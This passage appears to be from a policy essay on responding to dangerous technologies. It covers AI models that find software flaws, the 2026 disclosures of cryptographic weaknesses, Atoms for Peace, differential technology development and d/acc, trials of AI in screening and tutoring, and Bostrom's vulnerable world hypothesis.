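Finding a flaw faster shortens only one of several consecutive steps needed to protect users. Suppose it takes 60 days to find a flaw, 20 to check and report it, 30 to write a patch and 60 to get most users to install it, for a total of 170 days. If a model cuts the search to one day, the total falls by only about a third, to 111 days. If the model also writes the patch in five days, the total is still 86 days, 60 of which are spent getting most users to install the patch.

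Mosk found no slowdown in the participants' repairs, which is some evidence that the software companies coped. But Mosk studied large companies, which can hire more programmers, while volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that everyone depends on. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check flaws found with AI, decide which are most urgent and pass them to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Commey, it had begun taking in reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

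Organisations left out of Glasswing could fairly complain that Anthropic had decided who would be safer. It had mostly chosen large American companies, and a small firm competing with one of them had to manage without the model. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of these.

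The number of partners understates how many people are protected, because a patch from Microsoft or the Linux developers protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical new partner could affect more than 100 million people. But these patches are not enough for a hospital whose main weakness is its own badly arranged network.

Admitting more defenders also raises the risk that an attacker gets in with them. If each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of letting a criminal use its account during the window, the chance of at least one failure is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. Anthropic said it was also moving slowly because a general release would need safeguards that block attacks without blocking defence, and as far as it knew, no developer had them yet.

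Most organisations received only a warning, without access to a model. In late August, more than 100 companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in an open letter telling organisations that they had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories expected AI to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead. This is forecasting in Toner's sense, but a waterworks with no security staff can do little with it. On 6 October, Anthropic opened its most capable models, with fewer blocks on security work, to any security professionals who qualified for one of three tiers of access.

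Meanwhile other developers were catching up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a similar leap in hacking ability in April. In June Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By September OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and planned to limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). These companies could still control who used their models. The first exception came in October, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model whose use no company could restrict, could turn published patches into working attacks much as Mythos Preview could.

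For that one skill, the partners' exclusive lead over the public lasted about six months. The window in the first worked case was the same length, but the 60% from that case does not apply to Glasswing. Commey lists the time from getting a model to having working protection among the things nobody has measured. Six months was clearly enough to repair many individual programs. Organisations that got access only in June or October had less time, in some cases only weeks, and that was probably too short.

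### The PHP fixes of October

A smaller case involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word had leaked early, so the developers lost part of the advantage of private reporting. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes.

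TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others did not rely on the patch alone, but also temporarily limited access to their sites. This inconvenienced readers, but an organisation can do it within hours and without knowing exactly how an attack would work. Organisations can also plan and rehearse it before anyone has found a particular flaw.

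By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). So attackers could use the flaws within five days of the fix, and perhaps sooner.

The patch alone is unlikely to explain the lack of mass attacks. If the same share of the remaining unpatched sites installed it each day, and half of all sites had it within a week, 61% would still have been vulnerable after five days. Other protective measures may have helped, or attackers may have needed more time to prepare attacks that worked on ordinary sites. Some attackers may also have broken in unnoticed. Five days without known mass attacks are therefore encouraging, but they are weak evidence that sites were patched faster than attackers could exploit them.

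The developers had finished their work by the first day. A huge number of website owners and hosting companies had to do the rest, and a better model for finding flaws would not have made them much faster.

### Weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said in a joint statement with two other American agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist a future quantum computer. The same day, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies endorsed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*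 (2026).

Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also knew of a discovery, and that its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid.

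It is less clear how serious the weaknesses are. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one widely used method was broken. Both accounts can be true, because cryptographers call a method broken once an attack takes much less work than it should, even if the attack is still impractical.

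This kind of flaw takes much longer to repair than a mistake in a program because the whole method has to be replaced, not just a line of code. Both ends of every connection must support the new method, including old equipment that nobody has touched in years. The NSA has warned that some equipment organisations buy today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

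Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems in several years' time, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. These are rich companies with excellent engineers, and they knew of the problem before almost anyone else, so a typical bank or town council will need longer.

The head-start formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Neither company has set a date for publishing its methods, so the window ends only when an adversary discovers or steals them, and the chance is m/(m + s). The times below are invented.

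| Adversaries' average wait | Chance for a defender who needs six months on average | Chance for a defender who needs five years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 17% |
| 2 years | 80% | 29% |
| 5 years | 91% | 50% |

Even if adversaries need five years on average, the slow defender has only an even chance of being ready in time. Defenders therefore have strong reason to hurry even without an immediate threat. It is already too late to protect some information. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read once they are able to. New encryption will not protect the copies they have already made.

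### What defenders need to know

Defenders can act on the December warning without the secret details because, whatever the weakness is, the remedy is to replace the old methods with the post-quantum ones. But an attacker would gain a great deal from the details. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify here than for an ordinary software flaw, where somebody must understand the mistake to correct it.

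The details would still help defenders decide what to replace first. Security researcher Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no affected methods and that the experts who know more have apparently agreed to stay silent. With no details from NIST, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the two most common families of public-key encryption were affected. Former NSA official Rob Joyce thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

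Soghoian's main fear is that panic will make organisations replace their encryption too quickly. Companies had years to plan and test their repairs for the Year 2000 bug, but they may now rush a similar effort, and a mistake could take down an important system. In that case, secrecy might make repairs faster but worse. The formula doesn't account for this, because it counts every deployment as a success.

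The secrecy was also incomplete, because it is hard to tell people what to replace without telling attackers where to look. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators in its guidance to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. The programmer Filippo Valsorda used the list to infer which method the hidden discovery probably concerned.

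Google had faced a similar problem earlier in 2026, when its researchers found a cheaper way for a future quantum computer to break a common kind of encryption. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* describes how they published a mathematical proof that they had the method without revealing the method itself. An outsider reproduced the result 63 days later. People who favour openness can conclude that secrecy gained only two months, while those who favour secrecy can conclude that Google should have announced nothing, because others then knew there was something to find.

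The December discoveries partly support the second view. According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had discussed them since the summer without the public finding out. Within days of the announcement, outsiders were publishing plausible guesses. But defenders outside those discussions did not know during those months that they needed to hurry. The government had at least ordered a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in June for another reason, so some preparation was under way.

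### Whether to slow the research

VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed reports of such a request. Reuters had reported that the agency was weighing limits on AI-assisted cryptography research, according to *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause, but said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

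Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports telling the authorities first and withholding dangerous details while people prepare, but treats this as separate from whether to look for weaknesses at all. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. If legitimate researchers stop trying, the weaknesses remain, and adversaries can still find them. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without one would make the same argument.

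The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI, made within months of each other, are good evidence that a third laboratory could find weaknesses too, but weaker evidence about how soon. Both companies have enormous computing power and were using some of the best models in the world, which nobody else had. A criminal gang is in a very different position, and even a state with good mathematicians might need several more years.

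One reason to pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work, and notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. An adversary that could not have found a weakness alone might quickly steal a finished attack. If the companies had stopped at the first sign of a weakness, there would have been less to steal, and defenders would still have known enough to start replacing the old methods. In the formula, a pause therefore lowers s, but it does not prevent independent discovery.

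Goldwasser's argument is strongest for the new methods. If everyone moves to a post-quantum method and someone then breaks it, they will have to move again, with even less time. AI has already helped to prevent such a mistake. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The discovery affected no production systems, so it caused far less disruption than it would have after millions of devices had adopted HAWK. At the end of November Anthropic also published research on the mathematics behind the new standards. Outside cryptographers found it interesting but saw no threat to the encryption in use.

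More research on the old methods would be less useful, because the government and the largest technology companies have already told everyone to abandon them. A stronger attack would mainly make that advice more urgent. We would therefore lose much less by pausing research on only these methods than by pausing all research on AI cryptography. But researchers could no longer learn which systems most urgently need replacing, and the pause would be hard to enforce, since a model that gets better at testing new encryption may also get better at breaking the old.

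## Investing in benign applications

Money spent preparing for an attack brings no return unless one happens, whereas a better cancer test is useful either way. Premise 4 is that such benign applications also offset or reduce the harm from a dangerous technology. They might do so in four ways.

- Compensation: the technology brings benefits that have nothing to do with the danger. Nuclear power stations supply electricity, but this protects nobody from a nuclear bomb.
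- Defence: people use the technology against its own harmful uses, as when the partners in Project Glasswing used an AI model to find flaws in their software before attackers could.
- Diversion: good uses take up talent, money or materials that harmful uses need. A physicist who works in a hospital is not designing weapons.
- Bargaining: a government offers civilian technology to other countries and asks for restraint in return.

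Only defence and diversion reduce the harm itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of a technology causes $100 million of harm a year and a government can pay for one of four programmes.

| Programme | Harm from misuse per year | Other benefits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation: new medical uses | $100 million | $150 million |
| Defence: software that stops 40% of attacks | $60 million | None |
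| Diversion: civilian jobs for a quarter of those who would have misused it | $75 million | Whatever they produce |
| Bargaining: civilian technology for a rival that agrees to talks | $100 million | Whatever the rival gains |

A government that simply adds up gains and losses would choose compensation, although this would not make the victims of misuse any safer. Bargaining reduces the harm only if it leads to an agreement that stops someone from misusing the technology. Such an agreement is a form of containment, obtained in exchange for the benign applications.

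Benign applications can divert a technology from harmful uses only if the technology is scarce. A kilogram of enriched uranium in a power station can't be used in a bomb at the same time, but a language model can help a doctor and a criminal at once. A successful application can even draw resources towards the dangerous technology. AI companies use revenue from ordinary customers to train more capable models, so demand for benign uses may bring dangerous abilities sooner.

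### Atoms for Peace

Probably the largest attempt to respond to a dangerous technology by promoting its benign applications began on 8 December 1953, with President Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations (Eisenhower, 1953). He accepted that secrecy had failed. The Soviet Union had the bomb, and he expected other countries, possibly all of them, to acquire the knowledge eventually. He also warned that no amount of spending on defences could make a city completely safe from surprise attack. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to a new international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and especially electricity generation in regions short of power.

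Eisenhower said the plan would promote research into peaceful uses, begin to shrink the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, show people everywhere that the great powers cared about more than weapons, and open a new channel for talks. He was therefore hoping for compensation, diversion and bargaining, but not defence.

Very little nuclear material was diverted from weapons to peaceful uses. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, the United States offered it about five tonnes of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and the Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms. The American weapons programme made hundreds of tonnes, and its arsenal grew from a little over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

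A later programme came closer to what Eisenhower had wanted. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. By then the Cold War was over, and Russia had more warheads than it wanted and badly needed the money. The sale made disarmament easier but probably wasn't the main reason for it.

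Under Atoms for Peace, countries received civilian nuclear technology in return for promising not to use it for weapons. Inspectors were supposed to check that they kept the promise, under a system called safeguards, but at first some countries got the technology without these checks. Eisenhower had seen it as an advantage that the plan could start before governments agreed on worldwide inspection. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, accepting a promise of peaceful use without a right to inspect.

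According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the United States supplied the heavy water for the Canadian reactor, and an American company won the contract to draw up blueprints for India's first reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. India also sent more than 1,100 scientists to train at American facilities between 1955 and 1974. It used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 test, which it called a peaceful explosion.

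Sharing civilian nuclear technology required a great deal of containment, which governments tightened in stages. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material and keep the right to civilian technology. India never joined, and after it tested a nuclear device, the main exporting countries formed a group to coordinate limits on their nuclear exports.

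Civilian nuclear technology has brought substantial benefits to set against its risks. Nuclear power stations produce about 9% of the world's electricity, and hospitals carry out tens of millions of procedures a year with radioactive materials, most of which come from reactors. Atoms for Peace was not responsible for all of this, because the Soviet Union and Britain were already building power reactors when Eisenhower announced the programme, and American hospitals had been receiving radioactive materials from a government reactor since 1946. The programme mainly brought the benefits to more countries, and sooner.

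### Did it slow the bomb or spread it?

Leonard Weiss, who helped to write the 1978 American law on nuclear exports, concludes in *Atoms for Peace* (2003) that the programme of that name accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, and he considers the question settled. An article from the Arms Control Association calls this conclusion correct but somewhat incomplete. Israel, India and Pakistan used American help for military purposes, but the programme also produced the IAEA and many other important parts of today's system for limiting nuclear weapons.

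The IAEA Bulletin (2003) defends Atoms for Peace more firmly. It accepts that the programme sped up the spread of nuclear knowledge, but argues that the number of countries with that knowledge would have grown despite secrecy. It also argues that the international rules would probably never have existed without the programme. The IAEA publishes the magazine and owes its existence to Atoms for Peace, so the magazine is not a neutral source.

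All three agree that the knowledge spread faster. They differ over how much the rules made up for this, and the answer can depend on the date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 countries might build a bomb. Under secrecy, each country acquires the know-how at a rate of 0.05 per year, and half of those that get it build a bomb at once. Under an open programme, all 30 get the know-how immediately, but because of inspections and treaties only one in six builds a bomb.

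| Years since the start | New nuclear powers under secrecy | New nuclear powers under the open programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 5 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 5 |

The open programme does worse for about eight years and better after that. Historians could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it, depending on whether they look at the early recipients or the whole period.

Nobody can know what the real rates would have been. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which is consistent with the IAEA's account but also with the view that most governments had other reasons not to build them. The United States also had alternatives other than secrecy. It could have shared radioactive medicines freely but withheld the methods for extracting plutonium, which it published in 1955, and it could have refused to supply anyone who did not accept inspections. Most of the medical benefit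 would have survived both restrictions.

### Choosing which technology comes first

Some writers want governments to make such choices deliberately, by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for this approach in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. In biology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

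*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) identifies three kinds of technology that may be worth speeding up. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, explains how they differ.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Leaves the basic technology alone but reduces the harm | Airbags in cars |
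| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Solar panels in place of coal |

Substitutes draw users away from the risky technology. Safety technologies depend on their users' cooperation. American forces, for example, were slow to adopt the code locks because many officers resented them, and Sandberg notes that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) later renamed the approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation* but kept the three kinds.

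The approach appeals most to people who doubt that bans can last. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that, as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important possible capability. This is an extreme version of premise 1, but even if it is true, the order in which people obtain those capabilities still matters. For example, if Europeans had developed vaccines before their ships first crossed the Atlantic, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

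Suppose criminals will have a new method of attack in five years, a defence will be ready in eight, and the attacks will do $1 billion of damage a year until then, or $3 billion in total. Either speeding up the defence or delaying the attack by two years would save $2 billion. But the delay works only if everyone who could release the method holds back, while a single funder can pay for the defence.

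Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage here. Suppose ten foundations consider a project that would make people safer, and each has only a 16% chance of recognising this. The chance that at least one of them pays for it is 82%, the same as the chance that at least one of ten scientists would publish a dangerous discovery by mistake. This helps only if a single foundation has enough money to fund the project alone. The foundation could also be wrong about what makes people safer, in which case the curse applies as before.

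According to Sandberg, a technical solution is most likely to work if it acts directly on the problem, if people can agree on whether it has worked, and if engineers can improve something that already exists. Post-quantum encryption meets these conditions well, and cryptographers had it ready before AI companies found the weaknesses in older methods. Sandberg expects less success with general-purpose technologies, which include AI, because they have many indirect effects.

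### Defence without a central authority

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that society should speed up technologies that make defence easier. He added a political condition, that society should prefer technologies that don't give more power to a few people at the top. He calls this approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential.

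One reason is that whoever controls a central defence can abuse it. Buterin also thinks free societies survive more easily where defence is easy. Switzerland can leave much of its government to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to end up permanently under a strong protector.

Buterin's examples of defences against disease include air filters, cheap tests and vaccines with openly published designs. His examples for computers include phones with a separate secure chip. Defending against misinformation is harder because people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin likes Community Notes, a system that adds a correction to a social media post if users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

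Some AI safety researchers objected that this would take too long, and that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, society must also slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling argument against the original essay and proposed two kinds of restriction in response. He would first make people liable for damage done with AI, beginning with users.

If that were not enough, Buterin would build a lock into industrial AI chips that stops them working unless several international bodies renew their permission every week. In an emergency, this could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He regards both measures as temporary, because anything that requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Like Toner, he would use containment to gain time for defence.

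### Tools that serve both sides

To speed up defence, people must be able to tell which technologies are defensive. But the mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever separate them (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*).

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives several examples of technologies that could either reduce risk or increase it. Vaccines save lives, but they could also protect an army that spreads a disease on purpose. A device that connects the brain to a computer might help people keep up with advanced AI, or help a company control them. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call such devices obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk included surveillance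 and superintelligent AI, which many people now consider serious dangers.

Even a device that can only stop missiles may help an attacker, as critics said of President Reagan's proposed missile shield. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop ten. If its rival attacks first with all its missiles, 90 get through and the shield is nearly useless. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 90 of the rival's missiles, it can stop the ten that remain. It can therefore attack without fear of retaliation, which gives the rival a reason to strike before that happens.

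Buterin replies that unclear cases do not discredit the distinction, just as people can value freedom while disagreeing about whether high taxes reduce it. Nielsen accepts that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. He finds it hard mainly to judge the long-run effects of new technologies, so he wants independent people to reassess them regularly. Regular reassessment is sensible, but experts can miss even a military use. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber.

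The reply works well for many tools, such as air filters, backups and stockpiles of masks, because they are hard to use in an attack. It works less well for AI models that find flaws in software, because attackers can use them too. A funder who can't judge whether a tool would help attackers or defenders more would do better to choose tools that are useful only for protection, even if they are less powerful.

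### Who pays for it

Buterin observes that new technology often repairs the damage from older technology, but insists that this does not happen automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it and industry found substitutes. Containment and benign applications worked together, since the ban gave companies a reason to develop the substitutes, which in turn made the ban affordable.

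Solar power needed decades of support. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar panel falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles. After ten doublings, the price is about 11% of the original (0.8¹⁰). Somebody had to buy the early panels when they were far more expensive than other sources of power, and a company that only wanted cheap electricity would have waited for others to do so.

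Buterin wants designs for protective technologies such as vaccines and medical devices to be open, so that people can check and copy them, but an inventor who gives away a design has less to sell. In most of the fields he wants to accelerate, the leading projects are proprietary. Ethereum users have tried schemes in which many small donors decide how to divide a common fund. Buterin concedes that critics had a point when they called these schemes popularity contests, in which well-known applications win money and the obscure software they rely on gets none.

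*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) describes a similar shortage of AI tools for countering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. AI could help inspectors review surveillance footage from nuclear plants, notice readings that suggest someone is removing material, and identify suspicious buyers in export records. Pan and Cheng think the technology for such tools already exists but companies have too little reason to build them. They propose taxing AI products, with higher rates for models that give more help to weapon-makers. Companies could offset the tax by contributing to defences against these weapons.

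Pan and Cheng take the idea for this tax from carbon offsets, but the comparison is loose. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, whereas nobody knows how many inspection tools would make up for a model that helps someone start an epidemic. They acknowledge that the risks may be impossible to quantify exactly. The tax could still pay for defences that no company would otherwise build, but a company that paid for its offsets would not necessarily have made the world safer.

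### Trials in hospitals and classrooms

The everyday benefits of AI are easier to measure, and several randomised trials reported results in 2026. The largest, in Sweden, compared breast cancer screening with and without AI in about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. For every 1,000 women with cancer, AI-supported screening would therefore find about 67 more, without more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% (ecancer, 2026).

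It is less clear how many lives this will save, because some cancers that screening finds would never have become dangerous. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better guide, since they include those that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence for this use of AI, but it is of little help in deciding whether to accept the spread of dangerous models, because only benefits that depend on that spread can compensate for it. The Swedish system reads X-ray images and can't write a fraudulent message or look for flaws in a web browser, so a country could have all of its benefits and still severely restrict language models.

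AI tutors depend on language models, and three randomised trials of them have had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress. If scores follow a bell curve, this gain would lift an average pupil above about 60% of pupils without the tutor. The stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor may also have widened the gap between them and the rest.

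*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without a tutor, as expected given that pupils seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

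These trials can't show why the results differ. The students were of different ages, used different products and took different tests, and Google was evaluating its own tutor. The teachers who led the sessions in Sierra Leone may have made the difference, or the tutor may have helped more there because the pupils already had less help. At the university, some students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from doing themselves. To find out, researchers would have to vary one condition at a time.

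The results support the claim that benefits don't arrive by themselves, since all three groups of students had a tutor and only one clearly gained from it. They also show that buying the technology is not enough. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first women in 2021 and published the full results almost five years later. In Sierra Leone, the programme needed teachers' time as well as computers. A government that expects such benefits to offset the harm from language models will have to pay for this work too, including trials with a comparison group, without which the university could easily have gone on believing that its tutor was helping.

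## Harms that cannot be repaired afterwards

Damage control depends on mistakes that people survive and learn from. If a university learns that its AI tutor is lowering grades, it can switch the tutor off, and its students can catch up. Engineers made cars safer partly by studying crashes, and companies strengthen their networks after break-ins. The most serious objection to damage control is that some mistakes could leave no survivors to learn from them, and others could do more damage the first time than a society can withstand.

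Humanity's record of recovering from its inventions so far is only weak reassurance, because a civilisation that had failed to recover from one would not be here to examine its record.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, not careful policy, and points out that people cannot uninvent a technology.

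Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb could have been made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, without uranium or plutonium. Szilard could not have persuaded many physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the students would have speculated about the reason, and some would have worked it out. Even if it had confiscated glass, pieces would have remained everywhere. Before long, people would have begun destroying cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

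In that world, premise 1 is true because the technology reaches everyone, but premise 3 is false because no preparation makes a city safe from a nuclear explosion.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

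1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have varied motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability.

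| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes |
| Type 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | Nuclear weapons that give victory to whoever strikes first |
| Type 2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C |
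| Type 0 | People go ahead in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

The last kind is less fanciful than the example suggests. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new bomb would explode with the force of 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tonnes, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

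Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### The case for surveillance, and the replies

Milder remedies would help with some dangers. Secrecy delays a danger only until someone rediscovers the idea. Controls on materials work for uranium but not for common materials such as glass. The threat of prison does not deter people who are willing to die. Speeding up protective technologies helps only if protection is possible. Ending all technological development would itself be a catastrophe.

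Reducing the number of people who want to destroy things would also do surprisingly little to lower the risk. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation if enough people used it, but nobody knows whether that would take one person, a million or something in between. That range contains six tenfold steps. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of them, halving the number of willing people, a drop of 0.3 of a step, lowers the chance of devastation by only about five percentage points.

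Bostrom therefore argues that only two changes would protect civilisation in general. States would need policing good enough to stop virtually any individual or small group from carrying out an attack, and the world would need an authority that could make states cooperate. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software scans the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

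Such a system would take years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. Bostrom therefore suggests that a state could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused.

This policing counts as avoidance, a form of damage control, because it would restrict the use of a technology without stopping its spread. Bostrom objects to any policy that works only most of the time, which includes most containment and most damage control.

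Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure because no rival state would be left to show a better way. A lasting world tyranny would also be irreparable, so the objection to damage control applies to surveillance and world government too. Bostrom replies that the system could require permission from several independent bodies before it operated, and that a careful project in calm times might forestall a worse one in a crisis. He presents his hypothesis as one reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, but does not judge whether they would be desirable overall.

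A system for identifying attackers would also accuse innocent people and miss some attackers. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The ratio could easily be worse. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, there are 8,000 of them among 8 billion people. A system that recognised 99.9% of attackers and wrongly accused only one innocent person in a thousand would accuse 8 million innocent people, or about a thousand for every attacker. It would also miss eight attackers. Civilisation could survive if each of them destroyed a city, but not if each could start a pandemic that kills billions.

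The plan may also be politically impossible. If a single attack could kill billions, every country would have to take part, including those whose constitutions protect privacy. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades without giving up their weapons. Bostrom takes this as a reason to start early, but it is also evidence that governments will never carry out the plan.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage over time. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that nobody has shown a data series with this trend, whether for guns, germs or computers. He also worries that policies designed for very unlikely extremes will turn out badly, just as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law".

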